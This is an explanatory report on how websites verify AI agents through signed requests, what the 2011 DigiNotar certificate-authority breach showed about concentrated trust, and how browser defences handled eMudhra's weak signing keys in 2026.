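# Compromise of central identity and trust authorities, and what it would mean for AI agents

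## How does a website decide which AI agents to trust?

An AI agent is a program, built on a language model, that carries out tasks for a person or a company, such as reading web pages, filling in forms, comparing prices and sometimes paying. A website receives an agent's visit as a series of ordinary requests, which are hard to tell from those of a person's browser, a search engine's crawler or a fraudster's script. Site owners want to admit some of these visitors and turn others away. Cloudflare's *The Internet has a second audience* (2026) reports that more than half the traffic reaching the sites Cloudflare serves is automated, and that AI agents are the fastest-growing part of it. Cloudflare's network sits between websites and their visitors, so the company is unusually well placed to measure this traffic, but it also sells tools for sorting it and so has a reason to publicise the figure.

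For decades, site owners judged visiting programs by their user agent string and IP address. The user agent string is a line of text in which a program gives its name, and any program can copy another's. The IP address is the number to which the network sends the reply. Cloud companies rent the same addresses to one customer after another, so a list of approved addresses is out of date the week after it is written, according to *Explaining Web Bot Auth* (Rijo, 2026) in the trade publication PPC Land. A shared password would be more reliable, but an agent that may visit any site on the web cannot arrange one with every site.

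The remaining option is the method browsers already use to tell a bank's website from an impostor's. The agent presents a credential, a digitally signed statement of who it is or what it may do. The website or service that checks the credential is called the verifier. Often a body called the issuer checks the applicant and signs its credential.

### Keys, signatures and certificates

A digital signature relies on a pair of numbers that a computer generates together. The owner keeps one, the signing key, secret and can give the other, the public key, to anyone. Software combines the signing key with a message to produce a signature, and anyone with the public key can check that the signature fits the message. The check fails if even one letter of the message changes. Nobody knows a practical way to work out the signing key from the public key, but anyone who steals a copy of the signing key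 can produce signatures indistinguishable from the owner's.

A digital signature is useful only to someone who knows whose it is. On the web, certificates provide that information. A certificate is a signed statement that ties a public key to a name, usually a website's domain name. A certificate authority (CA) issues it after checking that the applicant controls the domain. When a customer opens her bank's site, the bank's server sends its certificate and signs a piece of fresh data to show that it holds the matching signing key. HTTPS, the secure form of web connection, starts with this exchange and encrypts what follows.

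A browser's maker decides which certificate authorities (CAs) the browser trusts. The browser comes with a root store, a list of CAs whose public keys it accepts. These root CAs seldom sign a website's certificate directly. Instead, a root CA signs an intermediate certificate, which lets its holder issue certificates to websites, and keeps its own key offline. To check a bank's certificate, the browser follows the chain of signatures from the bank to the intermediate to the root, and stops when it reaches a key on its list. Passports work in a similar way. A local office issues the passport on a government's authority, and the border officer has a list of governments to accept.

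Software generally accepts a certificate for any website from any certificate authority (CA) in its root store. Choosing a careful CA therefore protects a bank less than one might expect, because a careless CA in the same store can also sign a certificate in the bank's name.

### Identity providers and session tokens

Companies usually verify identity through an identity provider, a service such as Okta that logs users or programs in to many other services. When an employee opens the payroll site, she lands on the identity provider's login page, where she enters a password and perhaps a code from her phone. The provider sends the payroll site a signed statement of who she is. The payroll site checks the signature and lets her in without seeing her password, and the expenses site and the customer database do the same for the rest of the day. The provider is the issuer here, and the other services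 are verifiers. The company has to protect only one login instead of dozens, but that login becomes a single target for intruders.

After the check, the service gives the browser a session token, a short piece of data that the browser sends back with each request so that the user doesn't have to log in again at every click. The token works like a wristband at a music festival, where staff check the ticket once at the gate and after that look only at the wristband. But a session token is easier to steal than a wristband, and anyone who copies it can act as the user until it expires, without the password or the phone.

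### How an agent signs a web request

Web Bot Auth applies the same tools in the opposite direction, with the visitor signing its requests and the website checking the signatures. Cloudflare proposed it in May 2025. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (2026), by Thibault Meunier of Cloudflare and Sandor Major of Google, sets out the current version. Suppose a company runs a travel assistant that looks up train times for its customers.

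The company first generates a key pair, which takes a few commands on an ordinary computer and requires no one's permission. Cloudflare's guide for operators, *Web Bot Auth*, gives the commands in full. The company then publishes the public key in a key directory, a small file at a fixed location on its own domain, which its server must deliver over HTTPS. The server should also sign the directory with the private key that matches each public key listed. This shows that whoever assembled the file holds those private keys, and it stops a stranger from copying the file to another domain and passing it off as their own. Meunier and Major recommend this step, and Cloudflare requires it.

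From then on the assistant signs each request it sends. Every web request carries headers, labelled lines of information that travel ahead of the content, and Web Bot Auth adds three of them:

- Signature-Agent gives the web address at which the verifier can find the key directory.
- Signature-Input lists the parts of the request that the signature covers, the time of signing, the time of expiry, a tag that marks the signature as a Web Bot Auth one, and a thumbprint, a short code computed from the public key, which picks out the right key in the directory.
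- Signature holds the signature itself.

The signature has to cover the domain of the site visited, or the full address of the page, so that someone who sees the request can't reuse the signature on another site. It also has to cover the Signature-Agent header, so that they can't attach another company's name to the signature.

An expiry time limits how long a copied signature can be used. Meunier and Major recommend a lifetime of no more than 24 hours. Rijo reports that Cloudflare suggests about a minute, because it does not check whether it has seen a signature before. The lifetime matters because a signature that covers only the domain name is valid for any request to that domain until it expires. A signature that the travel assistant made to read a timetable could also be used to submit a booking form. An operator can limit this reuse by also signing the page address and the type of request.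 Signing the content of a submitted form takes an extra step, which Meunier and Major leave optional because most automated traffic only reads pages.

The railway's server fetches the key directory from the address in the Signature-Agent header, unless it has a recent copy. It finds the key that matches the thumbprint, then checks the signature and the dates. Meunier and Major want verifiers to distinguish three outcomes. A request is verified if every check passes, invalid if any check fails, and unverified if the server could not complete the checks, for instance because the directory did not respond. They advise treating an unverified request as one clue among others.

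The verifier must remember each key together with the directory address it came from. If it remembered only the key, an impostor could publish his own key, wait until verifiers knew it, and then sign requests whose Signature-Agent header gave the travel company's address. The verifier would recognise the key and attribute the requests to the travel company, which could not detect this because nobody would have opened its directory. Since the address, rather than the key, identifies the agent over time, the company can replace an old key and sites will still recognise its agent.

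A busy site may also check one signature and then give the agent a session token for the rest of the visit. This saves computing but brings back the risk that a thief could copy the token.

### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature proves that somebody who holds a key listed at a given address signed the covered parts of the request. For most purposes, that tells the site which operator's key was used. Meunier and Major write that the signature "says nothing about who operates the Agent", whether the agent is benign or whether anyone authorised the request. A fraudster can register a domain that looks like the travel company's, publish a key there and produce valid signatures. An operator with a bad record can drop its address and start again under a new one, which the protocol is not designed to prevent. Its designers intended it for honest operators who want sites to recognise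 them.

The signature also doesn't identify the customer the agent is acting for. The railway sees one travel assistant, which may be serving thousands of people, and if one of them abuses the site, the railway has only poor options. Cloudflare's *Agents aren’t humans (but they kinda are)* (2026) explains that the agent's operator stands between the server and the user and hides the user from the server. Rijo (2026), in *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues*, reported a partial remedy, a hashed user ID (a scrambled code standing for one account) that lets a site act against a single account behind a shared agent. The software behind the request is also hidden unless the operator adds attestation, which is evidence of what a machine is running, signed with a key that traces back to the hardware maker.

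Websites therefore need other evidence of good conduct, which at present comes from the companies that run verification networks. Cloudflare's *Verified bots* requires bots and agents to identify themselves honestly, by a Web Bot Auth signature or one of the older methods. They must also keep to a reasonable rate of requests, follow the instructions that site owners publish for crawlers in a file named robots.txt, and not attack sites or evade their owners' preferences. In October, Cloudflare's *Continuous accountability for Verified bots* (2026) announced a system for continuously checking whether verified bots follow robots.txt and slow down when a server tells them that they are sending too many requests. The reason given in the post's summary is that identity alone does not guarantee responsible behaviour. Cloudflare's *Unveiling good and bad behaviors on the Agentic Internet* describes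 the underlying register, BotBase, which is meant to hold facts about all known bots, including bad ones. The company withdraws verified status from bots that abuse it.

In practice, a site owner's decision depends on a signature that identifies the operator's key, a reputation that a network's register attaches to that key, and a rule the owner picks. Customers of Akamai, a rival network, can allow, challenge, delay or block a validated bot, according to the company's *Redefine Trust with Web Bot Authentication*.

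### Where the trust collects

In Web Bot Auth, an agent's operator makes its own key and publishes it on its own domain. The protocol has no issuer that vets the key or the domain, so a site owner's trust has to be based on something else. Browserbase, a company that hosts browsers for other people's agents, compares the signature it gives an agent to a passport in its account of its work with Cloudflare. That overstates what the signature shows, because a government vouches for a passport's holder.

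A thief who copies an operator's signing key can send requests that pass as the operator's at every site that checks signatures. The operator can respond only by deleting the public key from its directory, because the protocol has no revocation, meaning a way to tell verifiers at once that a key is bad. Each verifier keeps accepting the stolen key until it refreshes its copy of the directory, and in Meunier and Major's sample directory, a copy stays fresh for a day. They say that only short signature lifetimes act faster. That seems right for a copied signature but doubtful for a copied key, since whoever holds the key can make new signatures with any dates.

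The number of agents that depend on one key varies by operator. Meunier and Major warn against sharing a key among unrelated agents. But Rijo reports that, as of September 2026, Amazon's Bedrock AgentCore, a service on which other companies run their agents, signed its browser traffic with a service key, and keys for individual customers were still only planned. Trusting or blocking such a key presumably means trusting or blocking every customer's agent that uses it.

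The key directory is another such point. A verifier accepts the keys it finds there because it fetched them over HTTPS from the operator's domain. Meunier and Major state that authority over the domain comes from that connection and that their other checks add nothing to it, so the newer system depends on the older one. An attacker who obtained a false certificate for the travel company's domain, and who could also divert a verifier's connection, could serve a directory that listed his own key. He would sign the directory with that same key, so the signature would not expose him. He could also serve a false directory by breaking into the company's web server or taking over its domain registration. These are inferences from the design, not accounts of known attacks.

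Directories can also go down. Meunier and Major tell verifiers not to discard stored keys when a directory fails to respond, since otherwise an outage would cut the operator off from every site at once. The rule is sensible, but a thief who had copied a key might be able to use it for longer by keeping the directory offline, so that verifiers never saw the corrected directory.

Trust is most concentrated in the verification networks. In most deployments, Rijo notes, a network in front of the site does this checking. The site's own rules then use the network's result, which on Cloudflare is a field marking the visitor as a verified bot. To be marked as verified, an operator must submit the address of its directory through a form and pass Cloudflare's review. According to *Cloudflare’s Web Crawler Flare-Up*, an article from the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, Cloudflare serves nearly 20 percent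 of the internet. A mistake in Cloudflare's register of verified bots, or an intruder able to edit it, could therefore affect many sites that don't check signatures themselves.

Meunier and Major designed the protocol so that an agent and a site need no prior relationship, but Cloudflare's programme requires one between the agent's operator and Cloudflare. Agent Community's *Web Bot Auth, not for agents*, an undated critique, objects that operators must apply, meet a policy and send enough traffic, and that they drop off the list if they become inactive. The writer accepts that this is useful quality control for Cloudflare's paying customers but calls it gatekeeping for everybody else. Both descriptions seem fair. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes internet technical standards, shares some of the worry. Its working group's charter, *Web Bot Auth (webbotauth)*, commits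 members to "taking care to avoid architectural bottlenecks". But the charter also rules out work on the reputation of particular bots, which leaves reputation to whoever chooses to keep a register, currently large private networks.

### How far this had spread by late 2026

An IETF working group adopted Web Bot Auth as a draft on 1 September 2026, though published accounts disagree on whether it has been adopted. The history page of the IETF's *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (2026) shows that Rifaat Shekh-Yusef, one of the group's two chairs, approved the text on that date. Until then, the proposal had circulated as a personal submission. Meunier and Major's *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic Architecture*, last updated in March 2026, still carries the standard notice that such a draft has "no formal standing", so accounts written before September were correct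 if they said the group had adopted nothing. The adopted draft is the group's working text but not yet a standard, and it lapses on 5 March 2027 unless a new version replaces it. The group is also late, as its charter set April 2026 as the date for sending a finished specification to the IETF's steering group for approval.

Companies began checking these signatures before the IETF had finished standardising them. Cloudflare has accepted them in its verified-bots programme since July 2025, and Akamai's bot-management products check them too. But Cloudflare's guide, as of late August 2026, followed older drafts and did not allow the form of the Signature-Agent header that the working-group draft now requires. According to that guide, an operator that followed the IETF's draft exactly would have failed Cloudflare's check.

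Rijo lists OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, Amazon's AgentCore and Google as signing requests. Google's support is the most tentative. It calls its implementation experimental, signs only some of its agent's requests, and advises sites to keep checking addresses first and treat signatures as a supplement. Vercel, Shopify and Stytch, which supply tools to website builders and merchants, have also added support. Visa and Mastercard moved early, working with Cloudflare in October 2025 to build their schemes for purchases by agents on the same foundation. Visa's scheme is called the Trusted Agent Protocol and Mastercard's is called Agent Pay.

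A gated agent web would be a web whose services refuse AI agents that lack a recognised credential. Only parts of it exist so far. The Korean edition of Cloudflare's announcement *내 사이트, 내 규칙* ("My site, my rules") says that, for domains joining from 15 September 2026, the default on pages that show advertisements is to block agents and crawlers that gather training data but allow search crawlers. Owners can change the setting. Because access also depends on a visitor's purpose, a valid signature alone does not guarantee it.

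Akamai's *Bot Management for the Agentic Era* reports that unverified bots make up the largest volume of bot activity on the internet, and warns that honest agents without proper authentication may be grouped with scrapers and fraud tools. Most web requests carry no signature, and Meunier and Major hold that a verifier can't infer anything about a sender from a missing signature. A site that blocked every unsigned agent today would block some of Google's own traffic.

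## What happened when DigiNotar was broken into in 2011?

To forge an agent operator's key directory, an attacker would need a false certificate for the operator's domain and a way to divert the verifier's connection. This attack is still hypothetical against agents, but in August 2011 somebody used both against Google's users in Iran. The certificate came from DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority.

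DigiNotar began in 1998 as a venture of Dutch notaries and by 2011 belonged to VASCO, an American security company. It sold certificates for websites, for electronic signatures with the legal force of handwritten ones, and for the Dutch government's online services. The main browsers included its root key in their root stores. Most of the public evidence about the break-in comes from Fox-IT, a Dutch security company that DigiNotar called in on 30 August 2011. Within a week, Fox-IT's chief executive gave interim findings in *DigiNotar Certificate Authority breach "Operation Black Tulip"* (Prins, 2011). *Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012) gave the full account a year later, after the team had copied the disks of 265 machines.

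### From the web servers to the issuing software

The intruder got in on 17 June through public web servers running an outdated content management system with known security holes, and left small scripts on them to move files in and out. A configuration file on one server held the password for a database in DigiNotar's office network, and the firewall allowed that server to connect to the database. By the end of that day the intruder was running programs inside the office network.

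The intruder took two weeks to reach the servers that issued certificates, which DigiNotar kept in a separate "secure network" with no direct connection to the internet. They were still scanning for a way in on 29 June and got in on 1 July by routing connections through machines they already controlled. They used home-made tools to run a remote desktop session through the port that HTTPS normally uses, so they could work on the issuing servers as if sitting in front of them.

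The intruder's first attempts to make a certificate, on 2 July, failed. After about a week of experimenting with the software, mostly outside office hours, the intruder succeeded at 13:05 on 10 July. That certificate was for *.google.com, which covers every Google subdomain. By midnight the intruder had made 283 false certificates. Another 124 followed on 18 July and 124 more on 20 July, a day after DigiNotar noticed something was wrong.

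### Why the intruder could issue at will

DigiNotar had better physical security than network security. To reach the issuing servers in person, an employee had to pass interlocking doors, a hand scanner and a PIN pad, and a colleague had to verify any certificate made by hand. But administrators could operate the same servers from their desks. Although the company had divided its network into 24 segments, the firewall between them had 156 rules with many exceptions. All the issuing servers belonged to one Windows domain, so a single administrator's name and password gave access to all of them. The password was Pr0d@dm1n, according to SecurityWeek's *Hacker Had Total Control Over DigiNotar Servers, Report*, and Prins judged it weak enough for an attacker to guess by trying combinations.

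DigiNotar kept its signing keys in a hardware security module, a device that stores keys and signs on request. An employee had to insert a smartcard to activate a key, but many keys were active all the time because the servers automatically signed fresh revocation lists, the lists of cancelled certificates that every CA publishes. With administrator's rights, the intruder could therefore use an active key by submitting requests, without stealing the key. On one server, Fox-IT found a script in the issuing software's programming language that contained two lists of 113 requests.

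Fox-IT could clear only one of DigiNotar's issuing authorities, the one that served shop payment terminals. The intruder had been on that server too and had left password-cracking tools there, but DigiNotar said the smartcard that activated the authority's signing key had stayed in a vault throughout, and an inactive key can't sign anything. DigiNotar had no record of when the smartcards for the other authorities were used.

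DigiNotar had remained in good standing despite these problems. *Operation Black Tulip*, by the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, points out that DigiNotar underwent a yearly independent audit against the European standard for certificate authorities, yet its servers had no antivirus protection and it kept insufficient logs.

### The company's silence

On 19 July DigiNotar repaired an automatic daily check, which then found certificates that were missing from the company's records. Staff revoked 128 of them at once, 129 more on 21 July and 75 on 27 July, and hired an outside firm to investigate. On 28 July they found that someone at an Iranian IP address had checked the status of one of the false certificates. By the end of the month they believed they had contained the incident, and they had not told the browser makers or the Dutch government.

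The three batches add up to 332, the number of false certificates that Fox-IT later recovered from the issuing servers' databases. DigiNotar had apparently revoked every false certificate it still had a proper record of. It had not revoked the most important one, the google.com certificate used in Iran, because that certificate's serial number survived only in a deleted file.

The public learned of that certificate on 29 August, 73 days after the break-in. DigiNotar had discovered the intruder on 19 July, after 32 days, but the people who relied on its certificates didn't know for another 41. Large-scale interception in Iran began on 4 August, so a warning on 19 July would have given browser makers 16 days to act before it started. ENISA argues that immediate reporting would have limited the harm considerably, and these dates support that. ENISA also says that eavesdropping went on for almost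 two months, but Fox-IT's records show about 25 days of heavy use.

VASCO's *DigiNotar reports security incident* (2011), issued on 30 August, said that DigiNotar had followed all relevant rules. That may have been true legally, since European law then required only telecommunications companies to report breaches.

### Why nobody could complete the list

Fox-IT identified 531 false certificates, 446 from one issuing server and 85 from another. Of these, 344 carried a domain name and 187 carried the name of another company's root authority, such as VeriSign or Thawte. The intruder had made many duplicates, so the 344 covered only 46 different names. These names included Google, Facebook, Skype, the Tor Project (which makes software for anonymous browsing), the CIA, Mossad and Britain's MI6.

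In September 2011 Prins wrote that he had no indication of any more rogue certificates. A year later Hoogstraaten and colleagues called the list of them non-exhaustive, because they had found several reasons to distrust the records behind it. DigiNotar kept its logs on the issuing servers, where the intruder had full control. One server's log has a gap of eight hours on 2 July, and another's has a gap of six and a half hours on 11 July. The intruder could also have backed up the database, issued certificates, and then restored the backup, which would have removed all trace of those certificates.

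Investigators may also have missed some false certificates, because they looked for names that DigiNotar had no reason to certify, such as the CIA's. A false certificate in the name of an ordinary Dutch company would have looked legitimate.

A certificate authority revokes a certificate by its serial number, but DigiNotar's logs recorded only names. Investigators found no certificate for 198 of the 531 log entries, so they had no serial number to revoke. They also found 236 serial numbers on four servers that matched no known certificate. Software faults may account for some of these. But five of them, including the google.com certificate's, appeared in records of browsers checking whether a certificate was still valid, so many probably belonged to false certificates.

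Even DigiNotar's older certificates were no longer safe to accept, because a date before the break-in did not prove that a certificate was genuine. The software may have allowed the intruder to copy a genuine certificate, including its serial number and dates, and change only the public key.

Fox-IT's remedy was to change how DigiNotar's server responded when browsers checked a certificate's status. Under the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP), a browser sends the certificate's serial number to a server run by the issuer. DigiNotar's server, following the usual practice, had answered "good" for any number it didn't recognise. From 1 September it answered "revoked" for any number missing from the company's records. The change helped only when a browser made the check.

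### How the certificate worked in Iran

Suppose that someone in Tehran opened Gmail that August. Her computer looked up the address of Google's server through the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's directory of addresses, and received a false answer. Her browser connected to the attacker's machine, which presented the google.com certificate and showed that it held the matching signing key. The browser traced the certificate to DigiNotar's root and treated the connection as secure. The attacker could then read her traffic while passing it on to Google, or show her a copy of Google's login page. Either way, the attacker could collect her password or session token and open her mailbox. The attacker could then use the mailbox to reset her passwords at other services, such as Facebook and Twitter.

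How the attacker produced the false answers is less certain. Hoogstraaten and colleagues think the attacker most likely flooded DNS servers with forged replies, which the servers stored and handed out until they expired. This would explain why the status checks came in peaks with sudden drops, since forged entries would have kept expiring. It would also explain how the attack caught people who connected through encrypted relays abroad. Interception equipment on Iranian lines should have missed their traffic, but by default their computers would still have looked up addresses on a local DNS server. Hoogstraaten and colleagues say that only detailed knowledge of the Iranian network could settle the question.

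Most browsers accepted the certificate, but Chrome rejected it because Google had built in an extra check on certificates for Google's own sites, a technique called pinning. On 28 August a customer of the Iranian internet provider ParsOnline posted Chrome's warning on a Google support forum and asked what it meant. Other users reported the same warning, and DigiNotar revoked the certificate the next evening.

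The number of victims comes from DigiNotar's status server, which confirmed the google.com certificate as good 654,313 times, to 298,140 different IP addresses, between 30 July and 29 August. About 95 percent of the requests came from Iran (the interim report had said over 99 percent). Most of the addresses outside Iran that investigators sampled belonged to proxies and similar relays, so some of their users were probably in Iran too.

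The number of people affected could be higher or lower than 298,140, because several people may share an address and one person may use several. Some old browsers also never made the check, and ENISA notes that attackers could have blocked or faked the requests. IEEE Spectrum's *DigiNotar Certificate Authority Breach Crashes e-Government in the Netherlands* gave the figure as some 300,000 compromised Gmail accounts. The logs can't support that claim, because they record which addresses received the false certificate but not what the attacker took from anyone.

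### The claim of responsibility, and the evidence

In early September, somebody using the name ComodoHacker claimed responsibility for the attack. According to IEEE Spectrum, he said he was 21 and Iranian, and that he wanted to punish the Dutch government for the conduct of its soldiers at Srebrenica, where Serbian forces killed 8,000 Muslims in 1995. He also claimed to have broken into four other CAs. One of them, GlobalSign, stopped issuing certificates while it investigated, then decided it was safe to resume.

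His name referred to a March 2011 break-in, in which hackers got into two Italian partners of Comodo, one of the largest CAs, and obtained nine false certificates for sites including those of Google, Microsoft, Skype and Yahoo. The person who claimed responsibility for that attack used the phrase "Janam Fadaye Rahbar", which Fox-IT cautiously translates as "I will sacrifice my soul for my leader". Fox-IT found the same phrase in the script on DigiNotar's issuing server.

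The phrase alone is weak evidence, since anyone could have copied it from press reports on the Comodo case. Stronger evidence is a copy of the Windows calculator that ComodoHacker signed with the google.com certificate used in Iran, which only someone with the matching signing key could have done. The signature ties him to the certificate, but it doesn't show whether he acted alone in breaking into DigiNotar or had any part in the interception.

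The evidence on location does not depend on anything he wrote. On 24 July the intruder connected to a DigiNotar web server without the usual relay and corrected the mistake five seconds later. The exposed address belonged to an ordinary broadband subscriber in Iran. Two weeks earlier, somebody had used the same address to test a false Yahoo certificate less than two hours after the certificate was created.

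Fox-IT confirmed the shared phrase and several traces that pointed to Iran. It did not establish the hacker's age, his motive or that he worked alone, although SecurityWeek wrote that Fox-IT had confirmed his claims. The press at the time suspected the Iranian government, which is understandable for an attack that touched 143 networks. But forging DNS replies doesn't necessarily require the networks' cooperation, so the scale of the attack doesn't settle who was behind it.

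### The collapse

Browser makers began to withdraw their trust in DigiNotar on 29 August. Mozilla (2011) released a version of Firefox without DigiNotar's root the next day. At first it made an exception for certificates that DigiNotar issued under the Dutch government's own root, because the government's security team had given an assurance that they came from a separate process. VASCO likewise described the government business as "completely unaffected". On 2 September, Fox-IT reported that the intruder had also breached the server that issued the government certificates. The government withdrew its trust on 3 September and took over DigiNotar's operations, and Mozilla dropped the exception.

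Mozilla's *DigiNotar Removal Follow Up* (2011) gave three reasons for permanently removing DigiNotar. The company had kept quiet for six weeks, even though some of the false certificates were for Mozilla's own browser add-ons site. Nobody could say how many false certificates existed, and attackers were using them.

Deleting the root from the list was not enough, because where another CA had also signed a DigiNotar certificate, software could follow that second chain to a root it still trusted. Mozilla (2011) therefore issued another update on 6 September that marked DigiNotar's root and several of its intermediates as explicitly distrusted. Frantzen reports in *More DigiNotar intermediate certificates blocklisted at Microsoft* that Microsoft also had to block such cross-signed intermediates.

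The Dutch government stopped trusting DigiNotar's certificates while the tax office and DigiD, the login that citizens use for government services, still relied on them. In the Tweede Kamer's *Vragenuur* (2011), the record of question time in the lower house, interior minister Piet Hein Donner explained that even 2 percent of doubt had been enough to treat the certificates as entirely unreliable. Security Management's *Geen zekerheid over veiligheid overheidssites* ("No certainty about the safety of government sites") reported that the government left the sites online because taking them down would have caused too much disruption, and that Donner advised visitors to be careful. According to Computerwoche's *Hackers steal SSL certificates for CIA, MI6, Mossad*, he told citizens not to log in until the sites had new certificates.

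Officials then had to obtain replacements from other suppliers. The old government certificates were not revoked until 28 September, 25 days after the state had declared that it no longer trusted DigiNotar. Even then, the Dutch government (2011) told parliament, the land registry, notaries and bailiffs needed special measures to keep exchanging documents. The tax administration kept using some DigiNotar certificates after 1 November, with extra precautions, and accepted the remaining risk. Ministers reported no serious disruption, according to Computable, a Dutch computing magazine, though they postponed a new on-board computer for taxis by about six months.

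VASCO predicted on 30 August that the impact would be minimal. The Dutch telecommunications regulator ended DigiNotar's registration as an issuer of legally binding signatures on 14 September, and a court declared the company bankrupt on 20 September, 22 days after the google.com certificate became public.

### Any authority, any website

Mozilla says Comodo survived and DigiNotar didn't because Comodo had detected and contained its false certificates and reported them immediately, so Mozilla could block them. Some commenters on Mozilla's post thought Comodo should have been removed too. Another replied that punishing a CA that owned up would teach the rest to hide their mistakes. ENISA points out that Comodo had about a quarter of the world market for website certificates, and that removing it would have broken so many sites that one could call it too large to fail. Because Comodo was both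 more open and much larger than DigiNotar, we can't tell from these two cases which counted for more.

A CA's power did not depend on its size. VASCO put the revenue of DigiNotar's website-certificate business at less than 100,000 euros for the first half of 2011, but most browsers accepted its signature on a google.com certificate just as they accepted that of Google's real CA. ENISA counted about 600 CAs that browsers trusted at the time, and each had the same power over every website. DigiNotar's weak password exposed Google, the CIA and Mossad, though none of them had ever been its customer.

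Users couldn't choose which CAs to trust. A political activist whose safety depended on private email had the same list of trusted CAs as everyone else. ENISA observes that because users had no choice, websites had little incentive to pick a more secure CA.

Website owners also had no dependable way to notice a false certificate. Certificate Transparency, the system of public logs that now lists newly issued certificates, did not yet exist. Google learned of this certificate because an Iranian user asked on its support forum about a warning.

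## How are failing certificate authorities caught and cut off today?

Google learned of DigiNotar's false certificate from a question on a support forum, and investigators never identified all the others. Browser makers have since built defences against both problems. They refuse website certificates missing from public logs, send browsers lists of certificates to block, and can withdraw trust from a root in stages. These defences faced a difficult test in October 2026, when a researcher showed that anyone could work out eight signing keys belonging to eMudhra, an Indian certificate authority.

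### Public logs of certificates

Certificate Transparency is a system of public logs of website certificates. Engineers at Google came up with it in response to failures like DigiNotar's. Before a certificate authority (CA) issues a certificate, it sends a near-final version to at least two logs. Each log returns a signed receipt, called a signed certificate timestamp, which gives the time and commits the log's operator to publishing the certificate within a set period, usually a day. The CA puts the receipts into the finished certificate, and the browser checks them when it connects to the site.

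Chrome, Edge, Safari and Firefox reject any website certificate that lacks valid receipts from public logs. A forger who has a CA's signing key can still make certificates, but anyone can see the ones he logs. Browsers reject the ones he keeps secret, as Root.cz's *Certifikační autoritě eMudhra unikly klíče, prohlížeče urychleně revokují* explains.

A log's operator also cannot quietly delete an entry. The log's software condenses all the entries into one short code, which the operator signs, and recalculates the code as the log grows. If anyone deleted or altered an old entry, the new code would not be consistent with the earlier ones, and a person who had kept an earlier code could prove it.

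The logs expose a bad certificate only if someone checks them. Site owners can search them or have a monitoring service alert them whenever a certificate for their domain appears, but even experts miss some. Between February 2024 and August 2025, the Croatian authority Fina issued twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1, the address of Cloudflare's public DNS service, without Cloudflare's permission, apparently for internal testing. Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) says that outsiders alerted the company, which admits that it should have caught the certificates earlier. The blog Unmitigated Risk adds that a log doesn't show what a certificate's holder did with it, and that attackers can also search the logs for careless certificate authorities.

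### Lists of certificates to block

Once someone spots a bad certificate, browsers have to stop accepting it. In DigiNotar's day, a browser checked with the issuer's server whether a certificate was still valid. An attacker who controlled the connection could block the check, and browsers usually accepted the certificate if they got no response. The check also revealed to the issuer, and to anyone watching the network, which site the user was about to visit. Mozilla's *CRLite* (2025) reports that these checks also delayed connections by a median of 100 milliseconds.

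Browser makers now send revocation data to browsers in advance. Chrome receives block lists called CRLSets, and Firefox receives a list called OneCRL for intermediate certificates. Since 2025 Firefox has also used CRLite, a compressed record of every revoked certificate that appears in the Certificate Transparency logs. It updates every 12 hours and requires downloading about 300 kilobytes a day. According to Mozilla's *Fast, private and secure (pick three)*, the comparable lists in other browsers hold only a small fraction of revoked certificates, so their makers have to guess which ones matter most. Mozilla is promoting its own browser here, though a short list is enough for the most dangerous case, a compromised intermediate. Mozilla's *Improving the Quality of Publicly Trusted Intermediate CA Certificates* (2021) counted nearly 3,000 intermediates under about 150 roots, and blocking one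 disables every certificate signed with its key.

### Removing a root

The heavier measure is to remove a CA's root from the root store. Mozilla holds a root's operator responsible for every certificate beneath it, including those that other companies issue under it, so a serious failure involving any of those certificates can lead to the root's removal. The Free Press Journal's *Why Did Apple, Google, Microsoft, & Mozilla Block Certificates* reports that Mozilla in 2016 and Chrome in 2017 cut off the authorities StartCom and WoSign over repeated faults.

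Deleting a root breaks every website that still uses one of its certificates. A browser maker can instead set a cut-off date and keep accepting certificates whose log receipts are older. Browser makers have also done this with very large authorities. Investigators couldn't have relied on the dates on certificates at DigiNotar, because the intruder might have copied the date from a genuine one. A log receipt is harder to backdate because its date comes from the log, not the CA.

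### Eight keys below 256

eMudhra is a listed company in Bengaluru that sells digital signatures for documents, identity software and, under the brand emSign, website certificates. The website business brought in about 1 percent of its revenue, according to Biometric Update's *eMudhra cryptographic failure raises questions about digital identity trust*. As with DigiNotar, a sideline carried the power to vouch for any website.

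The eight keys were of a type called P-384. The private key is a whole number, d, and the public key is the point that a computer reaches by adding a fixed, published point, G, to itself d times on a particular curve:

Q = d × G

Calculating Q from d is quick even when d has 116 digits, as it normally does, because the computer can use repeated doubling. Nobody knows a practical way to work backwards from Q to d when d is that large and random. But if d is less than 256, anyone can calculate the first 255 multiples of G and see which one matches the public key in the certificate.

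eMudhra's eight private keys were 4, 56, 66, 115, 155, 156, 230 and 237. OKdiario's *La clave secreta era el número 4* (2026) takes the list from an analysis by Cloudflare. Scott Helme, a security researcher, recovered all eight on his laptop in less than a second. With a stolen key, he pointed out, one can at least ask who has it. Here the keys had in effect been public since the certificates existed, according to his remarks in Help Net Security's *eMudhra security blunder left trusted CA signing keys exposed to anyone*.

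The fault goes back to 30 April 2025, when eMudhra held a key ceremony, the formal procedure in which a CA generates its keys. iTnews' *eMudhra fiasco widens* quotes the company's incident report on what went wrong. Staff generated the keys on hardware security modules from one manufacturer, Utimaco, and planned to move them to modules from another, Crypto4A, for a facility in the United States. They wrote their own script for the transfer and switched off the first module's government-approved security mode for that step. One line of the script kept only the first byte of each private number, which can't hold a value above 255, and discarded the rest.

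The ceremony therefore produced two sets of keys, the strong originals and the damaged copies, under similar labels. Staff picked the weak keys when preparing the certificates. Six of the resulting intermediates could issue website certificates, and two could issue certificates for signing software. In May 2025 another authority, Sectigo, cross-signed all eight, so they chained to one of Sectigo's roots as well as to eMudhra's.

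iTnews puts the batch at 16 keys, while Help Net Security, citing Mozilla, puts it at 24 intermediates. The figures would be consistent if Mozilla counted the eight cross-signed certificates separately, but neither outlet says it did.

### How the keys went unnoticed

The weak keys lasted about 17 and a half months, during which eMudhra passed two cycles of independent audit under WebTrust, the standard that auditors commonly apply to CAs. DigiNotar had also passed its audits, but its weaknesses were spread over a whole network, while a short program could have found eMudhra's. In its report, eMudhra admitted that "nothing in the ceremony tested CA key strength" and that nobody compared the certified keys with the originals. It also noted that the Baseline Requirements, the rules that browser makers impose on CAs, don't require such a check. Mozilla had automated part of its oversight in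 2021, but the automation reads the auditors' letters, so it depends on what the auditors look for.

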